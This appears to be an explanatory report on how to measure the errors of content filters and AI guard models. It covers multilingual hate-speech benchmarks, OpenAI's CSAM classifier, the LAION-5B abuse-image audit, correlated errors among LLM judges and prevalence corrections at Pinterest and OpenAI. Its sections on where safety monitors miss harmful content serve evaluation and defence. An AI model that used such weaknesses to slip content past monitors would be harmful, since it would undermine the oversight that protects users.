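Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge sentences largely by their form and not by what the sentences do. They compared each system with native speakers in each language, and the system did reliably worse in 51 of the 55 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The English comparisons favour the native speakers, because HateCheck's makers kept only English sentences on which most annotators agreed. Without English, the systems still did reliably worse in 46 of 50 comparisons.

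Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the researchers gave them isolated sentences from a hate-speech test. A guard model might reasonably classify a quoted threat as unsafe when it arrives as a request with no explanation. This could account for many of the false alarms, including those behind PolyGuard's rates of around 60%. It is a weaker explanation for the poor results in Arabic and Hindi, since the task was equally unfamiliar in every language.

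The sentences were also artificial, and none of the eleven languages is among those with the least training data, so the experiment may understate how uneven filters are. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, and if the learned systems were trained on its sentences, their results would look better than they should.

Two of the three researchers are founders of Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third is a senior advisor there. They disclose an interest in the view that filters should look at behaviour instead of vocabulary. They tested no Tuteliq product and used public sentences and open models, so others can repeat the measurements. Their data support the claim that existing filters depend too much on wording. They did not test whether a filter built around behaviour would do better, and they say the necessary test sets don't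 yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test closer to what guard models actually do. The benchmark consists of requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, in 13 language settings that include Arabic but not Hindi. The researchers extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in the original languages, then wrote requests that break each rule and similar requests that mention the same dangerous subject for an acceptable purpose. A guard model that reacts mainly to alarming words will flag both kinds of request.

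Zhao and colleagues generated all this text directly in each language. Developers often translate English test data instead, and a filter may handle translated sentences better than the ones people write. Five large language models labelled each item by judging it against the relevant rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the borderline cases on which filters are most likely to fail. Human annotators who judged a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so a guard model that matched every label would still disagree with people on nearly one judgement in five.

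Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guard models. The larger one, BabelGuard-7B, had the best F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) on the benchmark, but it had an advantage because they trained it on 31,000 other items produced by the same process as the benchmark. It also had the highest average F1 on six older benchmarks, which is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar text.

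### Known files and new images

For child sexual abuse images, the equivalent of a word list is a database of fingerprints from known files. Perceptual hashing gives similar images similar fingerprints, so the filter can often recognise a resized or compressed copy. If an image isn't in the database, the filter can miss it, just as a word filter misses an unlisted word, and someone can fix the gap by adding the image's fingerprint.

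Matching can catch copies of known AI-generated abuse images, but not newly generated ones. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, notes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that receives reports of such material, offers a list of known AI-generated abuse images.

A classifier can catch new images because it analyzes what an image shows. Before OpenAI released its own classifier, it compared uploads with known files from its child safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and ran Thorn's classifier to look for new abuse images. When reviewers confirm an image that the classifier has flagged, they can add its fingerprint to the list of known files, so detecting later copies no longer depends on the classifier's score.

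In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier and a model card, a document describing how developers trained and tested a model (OpenAI, 2026). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that NCMEC gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases for training and evaluation. Outside researchers can't easily repeat such a test, because possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries.

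The card reports a large difference by race. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the classifier's main signal missed about 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups. They caution that the figures apply to real use only if the test images are representative, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

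Either classifier weakness could produce this gap. If the training data contained few images of Black children, the classifier may be worse at recognising abuse in them. Or it may recognise the abuse but give the images lower scores, so that more of them fall below a common threshold. The detection rates alone don't show which explanation is right. Measuring how well the classifier ranks abusive images above harmless ones within each group would help, as AUC did for the languages.

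A matching filter doesn't need to interpret an image, so a child's appearance has no effect on whether a listed file matches. But the list can be uneven, because it contains only abuse that somebody has found and reported. If investigators find fewer images of some children, the filter will protect those children less, and tests on listed files won't reveal the gap.

OpenAI also tested the classifier on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, and the new one flagged 520 with as many abusive images among them, precision would rise from 20%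 to 38%.

This helps reviewers, who have to look at far fewer harmless images. But the comparison gives little information about recall, because every figure in it would stay the same if both tools missed another 200 abusive images.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that can't be ranked or averaged because they measure different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is precision for only the highest-scoring images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends partly on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children, which is recall for one kind of material. All three figures reached the public through OpenAI. Precision falls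 where abuse is rarer, so a platform needs to check flags on its own uploads before it relies on a figure like fal's.

Organisations are already meant to use the tool alongside human review. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes how the classifier's scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. ROOST, which makes free safety software and was a partner in the launch, adds in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI approves access only for organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

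Rodriguez and colleagues describe the card's limitations section as covering field-wide problems, such as the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. Buyers of other classifiers usually know less. Tech Policy Press points out that some vendors train on real abuse images while others use proxies, and that these models fail differently. A model trained on proxies may miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. An engineer choosing between products typically can't find out which method a vendor used, let alone how much abuse the product misses.

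### Upkeep, inspection and cost

The differences between lists and classifiers continue after a company has installed them.

| | List of words or known files | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | People add and remove entries, and each change works immediately | Developers collect examples, retrain the model and check the threshold |
| Auditability | Anyone with access can trace a verdict to an entry | Tests give error rates but rarely explain a verdict |
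| Cost | Little computing, but regular work on the list | More computing, especially for large guard models, and labelled data |
| Drift | Misses grow as new words and images appear | Misses grow in the same way, and verdicts can change with each version |

Companies can share the upkeep of a file list. NCMEC maintains its lists for many services, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, offers small businesses a matching service that, according to OpenAI, requires little technical expertise. But companies have to trust the organisation that keeps the list, because they can't inspect the illegal image behind a fingerprint the way anyone can read and question an entry in a word list.

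The experiment by Sabadin and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference in computing needs. The smaller learned models ran on an ordinary workstation, but the two larger guard models needed a rented graphics processor. Because guard models are slower, the researchers ran them on only a sample of the harmless sentences in most languages. A company that filters every message needs this computing power continuously, which is one reason to put a word list first in a cascade, even though it adds misses.

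Some newer guard models, such as BabelGuard-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy each time they judge an item, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI can update the policy of the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard faster than it could retrain a classifier, although this kind of reasoning takes more computing and time. These models are as easy to update as a list, but they still make the kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. Anyone can read the policy and see that it forbids praise for a terrorist attack and allows news reports, but only a test will show whether the model flags a newspaper article that quotes the praise.

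## How can anyone tell how much a filter has missed?

The easiest way to check a filter is to review what it flagged, since those items are already in a queue. In the million-document case, reviewers who read all 28,800 flagged documents would find 9,000 harmful ones and correctly report a precision of 31%, but they would learn nothing about recall. If the collection had held another 9,000 harmful documents and the filter had missed them all, recall would have been 47% instead of 90%, and the reviewers would still have read the same 28,800 documents.

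Verification bias arises when people check the true status of only some items and choose those items based on the filter's verdict. Anyone who calculates recall from flagged items alone will get 100%, because the filter caught every harmful item in that sample. The false alarm rate will also be 100%, because every harmless item in the sample is a false alarm.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to correct an automatic judge's verdicts with a small set of items that people have labelled. The methods assume that neither the judge's verdict nor the true answer affects which items people label. A review of flagged items violates this assumption because the verdict determines which items are reviewed. User complaints violate it too, because people report only the failures they notice. Complaints are also unavailable for a training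 set, which has no users to make them.

Running the filter again on the documents it passed won't reveal what it missed. They all scored below the threshold the first time and will do so again, so the filter will flag none of them, whether 1,000 or 100,000 are harmful. The same mistake is less obvious when a company filters its training data with a classifier and later uses that classifier to grade the finished model's answers.

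### Sampling what the filter passed

People can instead read a random sample of the passed documents. The filter passed 971,200 documents, 1,000 of them harmful, so a sample of 3,000 will contain about three harmful documents on average. If reviewers find exactly three, their best estimate is 971 misses in the whole collection, close to the true 1,000. But because they found so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to about 2,840 misses, which means the filter's recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

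Finding nothing is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a share q of the passed documents is harmful, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none of them is

**(1 − q)^3000**

The chance of finding no harmful documents in the sample falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. A sample with none therefore gives 95% confidence only that the whole set contains no more than about 970. The set actually contains 1,000, and slightly fewer than one sample in twenty would miss them all.

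A precise figure takes far more reading. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, reviewers need to find roughly 100 harmful documents, which means reading about 97,000. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 800 hours.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in a review of flagged items, because almost everything in the sample is harmless. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless documents harmful, a sample of 3,000 will produce 15 false positives alongside the three documents that are actually harmful, and the estimate will be six times too high. A second reader can check all 18 in a few minutes. Finding harmful documents that the first reader missed is harder, because someone would have to reread the whole sample.

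If the filter is a classifier, reviewers can use its scores to find more missed documents for the same amount of reading. Suppose 50,000 of the passed documents scored just below the threshold and the other 921,200 scored much lower. Reviewers could read 2,000 from the first group and only 1,000 from the second. Each document read would then represent 25 documents in the first group and about 921 in the second. Multiplying the number of missed documents found in each group by these weights keeps the uneven sampling from biasing the estimate, as long as every passed document had a known chance of selection. Companies can sample routinely, as Pinterest does every day.

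How much this helps depends on where the misses are. A simple random sample of 3,000 gives an estimate with a typical error (its standard error) of about 570 documents. The weighted sample also uses 3,000 documents, but its typical error varies:

| Misses in the high-scoring group | Misses in the low-scoring group | Typical error of the weighted estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 950 | 50 | 260 |
| 800 | 200 | 450 |
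| 200 | 800 | 860 |

Weighting cuts the error by more than half when nearly all the misses are near misses, but a weighted sample is worse than a simple one when most of the misses have low scores. In the last row, reviewers would find no harmful documents in the low-scoring group about 42% of the time. They would then estimate around 200 misses, a fifth of the true number, and couldn't tell from the sample that the estimate was too low.

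A developer can't tell in advance which row applies. Misses could easily score very low if they are in a language the classifier handles badly or of a kind it was never built to detect. Reporting the uncertainty for each group separately guards against this. If a sample of 1,000 from the low-scoring group contains no misses, the group could still contain up to about 2,750.

Some documents have no classifier score to sample by. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the blocklist passed more than 90% of the documents as safe, so the classifier never scored them. The sample needs a separate group for those documents, or the estimate will cover only the small part of the collection that the classifier examined.

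### Comparing two filters

Another approach requires much less reading. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If half the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and two content filters can take the place of the two catches:

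**estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both**

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 harmful items. Filter A catches 8,000, filter B catches 7,000, and 6,500 of these are the same items. People have checked both lists and removed the false alarms. The formula gives 8,000 × 7,000 / 6,500, or about 8,615 harmful items in total. The two filters together found 8,500, so the estimated number missed by both filters is about 115, while the true number is 1,500.

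| | Caught by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caught by A | 6,500 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Missed by A | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The formula assumes that B is equally good at finding the items A caught and the items A missed. B found 81% of the items A caught, so the formula treats 81% as B's recall on all items. But B found only 25% of the items A missed. The filters tend to miss the same items, perhaps because they learned from similar examples or because vague wording gets past both, as it can in a cascade. If their misses had been independent, both would have caught the same 5,600 items, and the formula would have given exactly 10,000.

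A developer can see only three of the four inner cells in this table, because the fourth counts the harmful items that both filters missed. The three visible counts would be the same if the filters were independent and the collection contained 8,615 harmful items, so no calculation on these two lists can detect the error. The comparison does show that A missed at least 500 harmful items, because B caught 500 that A did not.

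Filters with different policies can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If A looks for hate speech and B for breaches of privacy, they will rarely catch the same item, and dividing by a tiny overlap inflates the total. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement among the four filters and three guard models in their audit. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give more weight to privacy and intellectual property, so its small overlap with another guard model may reflect different policies as much as different accuracy.

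Two filters can also work in different ways and still make related decisions. One of the four filters was a list of sexual words that ignores context, yet its agreement with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was about 0.50. These figures include agreement on harmless sentences, and the two students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. Much of the overlap may therefore be shared false alarms, so people have to check both lists before applying the formula.

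### Judges unrelated to the filter

A different judge, human or automatic, can also grade what the filter let through. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of why the judge needs to be different. The researchers trained language models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective, a toxicity classifier developed by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The strictest version excluded every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. The researchers then had each model continue snippets of web text and scored the continuations, again with Perspective.

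By this measure, the filtering worked very well. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each harmless snippet. The model without the extra filtering produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for 44% of snippets, and the model with the most strictly filtered training data did so for 17%. When the researchers added an output filter, the figure fell to 1%. They used a different classifier for the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter the continuations and score them.

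Human raters then judged 300 continuations for each setup, with at least three raters per continuation. A random sample would have included very few high scores, so the researchers selected high-scoring continuations more often and weighted the ratings to compensate. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so filtering did make the models less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest filtering most were false alarms. Of the continuations from the strictest model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

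This is to be expected when the same classifier does both the filtering and the scoring. Filtering removes the text that Perspective flags as toxic, so the model rarely produces such text, and a larger share of the remaining high scores are mistakes. Further filtering to lower the score might mostly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

Welbl and colleagues documented only false alarms this way, but the same reasoning suggests a problem with misses. Toxic text that Perspective scores too low stays in the training data, and if the model learns to write similar text, Perspective will probably score that too low as well. Their comparison of high scores can't measure how often this happens.

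Human raters are slow and don't always agree. In this study, their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many researchers now use other language models as judges, often several at once, assuming that different models make different mistakes.

Recent tests contradict that assumption. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would have been expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

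A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent judges:

**effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and k judges count as k independent ones. If all the judges make the same errors, ρ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli measured a ρ of 0.39, so the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. Kohli estimates that hard items, which can make models fail together, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

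More capable judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The models were right about 92% of the time on a general test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, they were right only 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. On those pairs, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and a majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average judge.

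Studies disagree on whether it helps to choose judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. Mixing models of very different ability did help in their test. The correlation between leading models and much smaller open ones was only 0.07, though the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

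Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human labels. If the reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automatic judge, and lists disagreement among raters as one possible cause. Wrong labels probably weren't the main cause of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, since deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed it.

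None of these four studies measured how well models find harmful documents that a filter has passed, and the correlation could be higher or lower for that task. Suppose a second judge with 90% recall checks the 971,200 passed documents in the million-document case, 1,000 of which are harmful. It would find 900 of them if its misses were unrelated to the filter's, but only about 400 if the correlation on harmful documents were 0.56. With a 2% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 19,400 harmless documents, so people would still have to check the results.

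It is safer to use the second judge's scores only to weight a sample of passed documents, and to have human reviewers classify the documents in that sample. Material the judge overlooks will then make the estimate less precise, but it won't bias it.

### The audit of LAION-5B

Checking a random sample cannot always show how much a filter has missed. The German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, for training AI models. Developers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION had tried to filter out illegal images, and in 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked how well this had worked for child sexual abuse material. Even by the highest confirmed or suspected count so far, fewer than one link in a million led to such an image, so a random sample of any practical size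 would almost certainly have contained none. American law also prevented Thiel's team from looking at the images.

The team therefore searched where abuse images seemed most likely to be. LAION's own classifier had estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe for general viewing, and the team started with the images it rated highest, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, which compared the images with known abuse images without the team having to download anything. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such material, then checked the matches and rejected false ones.

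Each image in the dataset has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what it depicts, and images with similar content have similar numbers. The team searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed abuse images and found hundreds of thousands of new links to run through PhotoDNA. They also ran Thorn's classifier on images that matched no known file and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Finally, they compared exact fingerprints listed in the dataset with a database from NCMEC.

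The resulting report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), describes many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones that outside organisations verified. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), outside organisations validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected cases the audit found.

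Thiel called his count "inherently a significant undercount". PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported, and Thorn's classifier makes mistakes. An abuse image that LAION's classifier had scored as harmless was unlikely to enter the first round of the search, although later steps could still find it. About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, and nobody could examine the images that had been there when developers trained their models. If dead links were as likely as live ones to have led to abuse images, the true total would be 43% higher for that reason alone. Thiel expects abuse images to disappear faster than others, which would raise the total further. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the real number could be two to five times what the team found. The team can't calculate a firmer estimate from the audit, because it didn't select images with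 known probabilities and so had no weights to apply.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. To find links to suspected abuse images, it compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints of images and links from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 suspected links it found, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of them, so it removed tens of millions of other links as well. It released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

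LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead by now. That is a reasonable limit on the number of working links to images that these organisations already knew about. But LAION also claims that the figure refutes estimates of many thousands, which doesn't follow. The search could find only known images, and the exact fingerprints that LAION used don't match an image that has changed even slightly.

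LAION's counts suggest that the lists were incomplete. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries in the dataset, the Internet Watch Foundation's matched 18, and Thiel's matched 1,714. Together they matched 2,236 distinct entries, so at least 1,089 of Thiel's matches were on neither of the other lists, and at least 504 of C3P's matches were not on Thiel's.

The overlap between C3P's list and Thiel's was therefore a little over 600 entries, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 3,100 to 3,200, about 900 more than LAION removed. This estimate is rough. Thiel relied on C3P to confirm what he found, so the two lists probably miss some of the same images, which would make the estimate too low. Any images on Thiel's list that were not abuse would make it too high.

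## What do a filter's errors do to reported rates of harmful content?

When a company counts harmful content with a filter, misses lower its figure and false alarms raise it, and the two cancel out only by chance. A collection a hundred times larger than the one in the million-document case would still have given 2.9% instead of the true 1%, because more data reduces random error but not the bias from the filter's mistakes.

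### The measured rate

As before, p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The filter flags a fraction r of the harmful share p and a fraction f of the harmless share 1 − p, so the share it flags altogether is

**measured rate = rp + f(1 − p)**

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, and the company counts them with a filter that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, the filter flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The company would therefore report a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

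When harm is common, the same filter gives a figure that is too low:

| True prevalence | Harmful items flagged, per million | False alarms, per million | Measured rate | Measured rate ÷ true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 9.09% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 800 | 18.08% | 0.90 |

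The figure is exactly right when there are as many false alarms as misses, which happens at a prevalence of f / (1 − r + f). That prevalence is just under 1% for this filter and about 17% for the filter in the million-document case. A company therefore can't tell whether its figure is too high or too low unless it already has a rough idea of the true rate.

When a harm is rare, a filter that catches more of it can make the reported rate less accurate. If recall in the chatbot example rose from 90% to 100%, the reported rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.20%, further from the true rate of 0.1%. Halving the false alarm rate would lower the reported rate to 0.14%. False alarms also make real progress look smaller. If the true rate fell by half, to 0.05%, the reported rate would fall by only about a quarter, and if harmful conversations stopped altogether, the company would still report 0.1%.

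A change of filter can look like a change in the content. With no false alarms, the measured rate is rp, the recall times the true rate. If 1% of posts are harmful and recall falls from 90% to 70%, the reported rate drops from 0.9% to 0.7%. The company could announce this 22% fall as an improvement, though its users see as much harmful content as before. In the chatbot example, false alarms matter more. If a new filter flagged two harmless conversations in a thousand instead of one, the reported rate would rise by 53%.

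### Correcting the figure

If the company knows its filter's error rates, it can work backwards to the true prevalence. Writing m for the measured rate and rearranging the equation gives m = f + (r − f)p, and therefore

**p = (m − f) / (r − f)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the chatbot example, it gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

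The corrected prevalence is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the company had measured its false alarm rate on material unlike its own conversations and got 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. If it had measured 0.05%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.16%, hardly more accurate than the uncorrected figure.

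Even a test on the right material may be too small to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless conversations and find 10 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could then range from under 0.01% to 0.16%. The correction also requires an estimate of recall, so reviewers have to look for harmful items among those the filter passed.

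The correction also becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. Chen and colleagues derive the correction's variance, which grows with the inverse square of that difference. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged 45.7% of the implicitly hateful Mandarin sentences and 41.5% of the harmless ones, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. At those rates, a one-point error in the measured flag rate would move the corrected prevalence by about 24 points. In English, the word list flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences than of the hateful ones, so an increase in flags would lower the corrected estimate of hate.

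Chen and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with a method called prediction-powered inference, which doesn't use recall or the false alarm rate. People label a random sample, and the researchers subtract the filter's average error on that sample from its overall rate. Suppose a filter flags 2.9% of all conversations. In a random sample of 5,000, it flags 3.0%, while people find only 1.1% harmful. The filter's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected overall rate is 1.0%. This is lower than the 1.1% that people found because the filter flagged slightly more of the sample than of the whole collection.

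Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and in their simulations its estimates were less biased and more precise. But it needs labelled items from the collection that the company wants to measure, and if harm is rare, few of those items will be harmful. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use error rates from a separate test, but only if the filter makes errors at the same rates on both sets of material.

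### The same papers under two detectors

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how many computer science papers language models had written. The same arithmetic applies to harmful content, but companies counting it usually lack something Elazar and Antoniak had, a large set of items they could assume were negative. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they treated every detection in papers from 2020 to 2022 as a false alarm.

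One of Elazar and Antoniak's two detectors, Alpha, uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate what share of the group is machine-written. On the old papers, it estimated 13.1% for review papers, which summarise earlier research, and 1.9% for other papers. They therefore corrected each group with its own false alarm rate. A single rate could have made the comparison between the groups worse. The other detector, a commercial classifier called Pangram, produced no false alarms on the old papers, so they left its results uncorrected.

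The two detectors still gave different rates for recent papers:

| | Alpha, corrected: 2023 | Alpha, corrected: 2025 | Pangram: 2023 | Pangram: 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both detectors show an increase too large for the false alarms in the old papers to explain. But the share for review papers slightly more than doubled according to Alpha and rose almost sixfold according to Pangram. Elazar and Antoniak point out that they can't check the detectors' errors on recent papers because nobody knows which ones a model wrote. Either detector's recall may have changed as newer models came into use, and its false alarm rate may have changed too, for instance if researchers picked up phrases from chatbots.

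### How Pinterest measures prevalence

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest, describes a system designed to keep these errors under control. For more than a year, the system has made daily estimates of how common several kinds of forbidden content are on Pinterest, a site where people save and share images.

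The system counts views instead of posts:

**prevalence = views of forbidden items / views of all items**

If one forbidden image gets 10,000 views and 99 harmless images get 100 views each, 1% of the images are forbidden, but that image accounts for just over half of the views. Pinterest can also calculate the rate for one country or one part of the site from the same daily sample, because it records where each sampled item's views came from.

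Each item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. Among images with equal views, one with a score of 0.8 is eight times as likely to enter as one with a score of 0.1. The calculation then weights each item to cancel this advantage. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they can enter the sample. For three policy areas, this method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many forbidden items as samples weighted by views alone.

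Pinterest uses the risk scores only to choose the sample, not as labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Pinterest can therefore replace a safety classifier without causing a false jump in the statistics.

A language model labels the sampled items. It receives each item's image or video frames, any text, and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and it returns a decision with a short reason. Because false alarms distort a low rate more than other errors do, the team adjusts the model's instructions to minimize them without letting recall drop too far.

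Before introducing a new statistic, Pinterest tests the model on items that policy experts have labelled and compares its results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. People then keep checking a random part of the daily sample. These checks matter because the experts' test set presumably contains many borderline items, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary views. On one policy's test set, some models had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If a labeller had a 2.7% false alarm rate on ordinary views and 0.1% of views were harmful, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about thirty to one.

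The choice of language model also affects the result. On the same test set, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Gemini also had more false alarms, so switching from Claude to Gemini would probably raise the reported rate even if the content stayed the same. Pinterest keeps its model version fixed where possible and tests each new version before adopting it.

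Pinterest normally leaves its figures uncorrected. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the model's results and human results approaches the smallest change the statistic is meant to detect. The chatbot example would meet the first condition, because its false alarm rate of 0.1% is more than half of the measured 0.19%. If the same filter gave a measured rate of 2%, the false alarm rate would be only a twentieth of the measured rate, too low to meet that condition. Dobi and colleagues don't correct every figure because people would have to check many harmless items to estimate a very low false alarm rate precisely, and any uncertainty in that estimate would make the corrected figure less certain.

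For the three policy areas, the system can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Staff are at first suspicious of a sudden rise, because labelling errors tend to inflate the rate when the content is rare. They rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts review the ones that most affect the estimate. If the labels were wrong, the team re-estimates the error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days. Experts usually find that the false alarms were borderline items. Pinterest counts these as errors because they don't break the written policy, but an inflated rate may still reflect something unpleasant that users saw.

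Outsiders can't tell how accurate the published results are, because Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence and the error rates for each policy confidential. The rule for applying the correction depends on how those two figures compare. Dobi and colleagues published enough detail for others to repeat the simulations and check that the method works. But the simulations use invented data, so nobody can learn from them whether one view in a hundred or one in ten thousand breaks a given policy.

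### OpenAI's estimates of mental distress

OpenAI has published absolute rates for ChatGPT, but without the error rates that a reader would need to correct them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
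| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. It says it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

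If the 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent is an uncorrected count, very different true rates could lie behind it:

| Recall, if it were | False alarm rate, if it were | True share of users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
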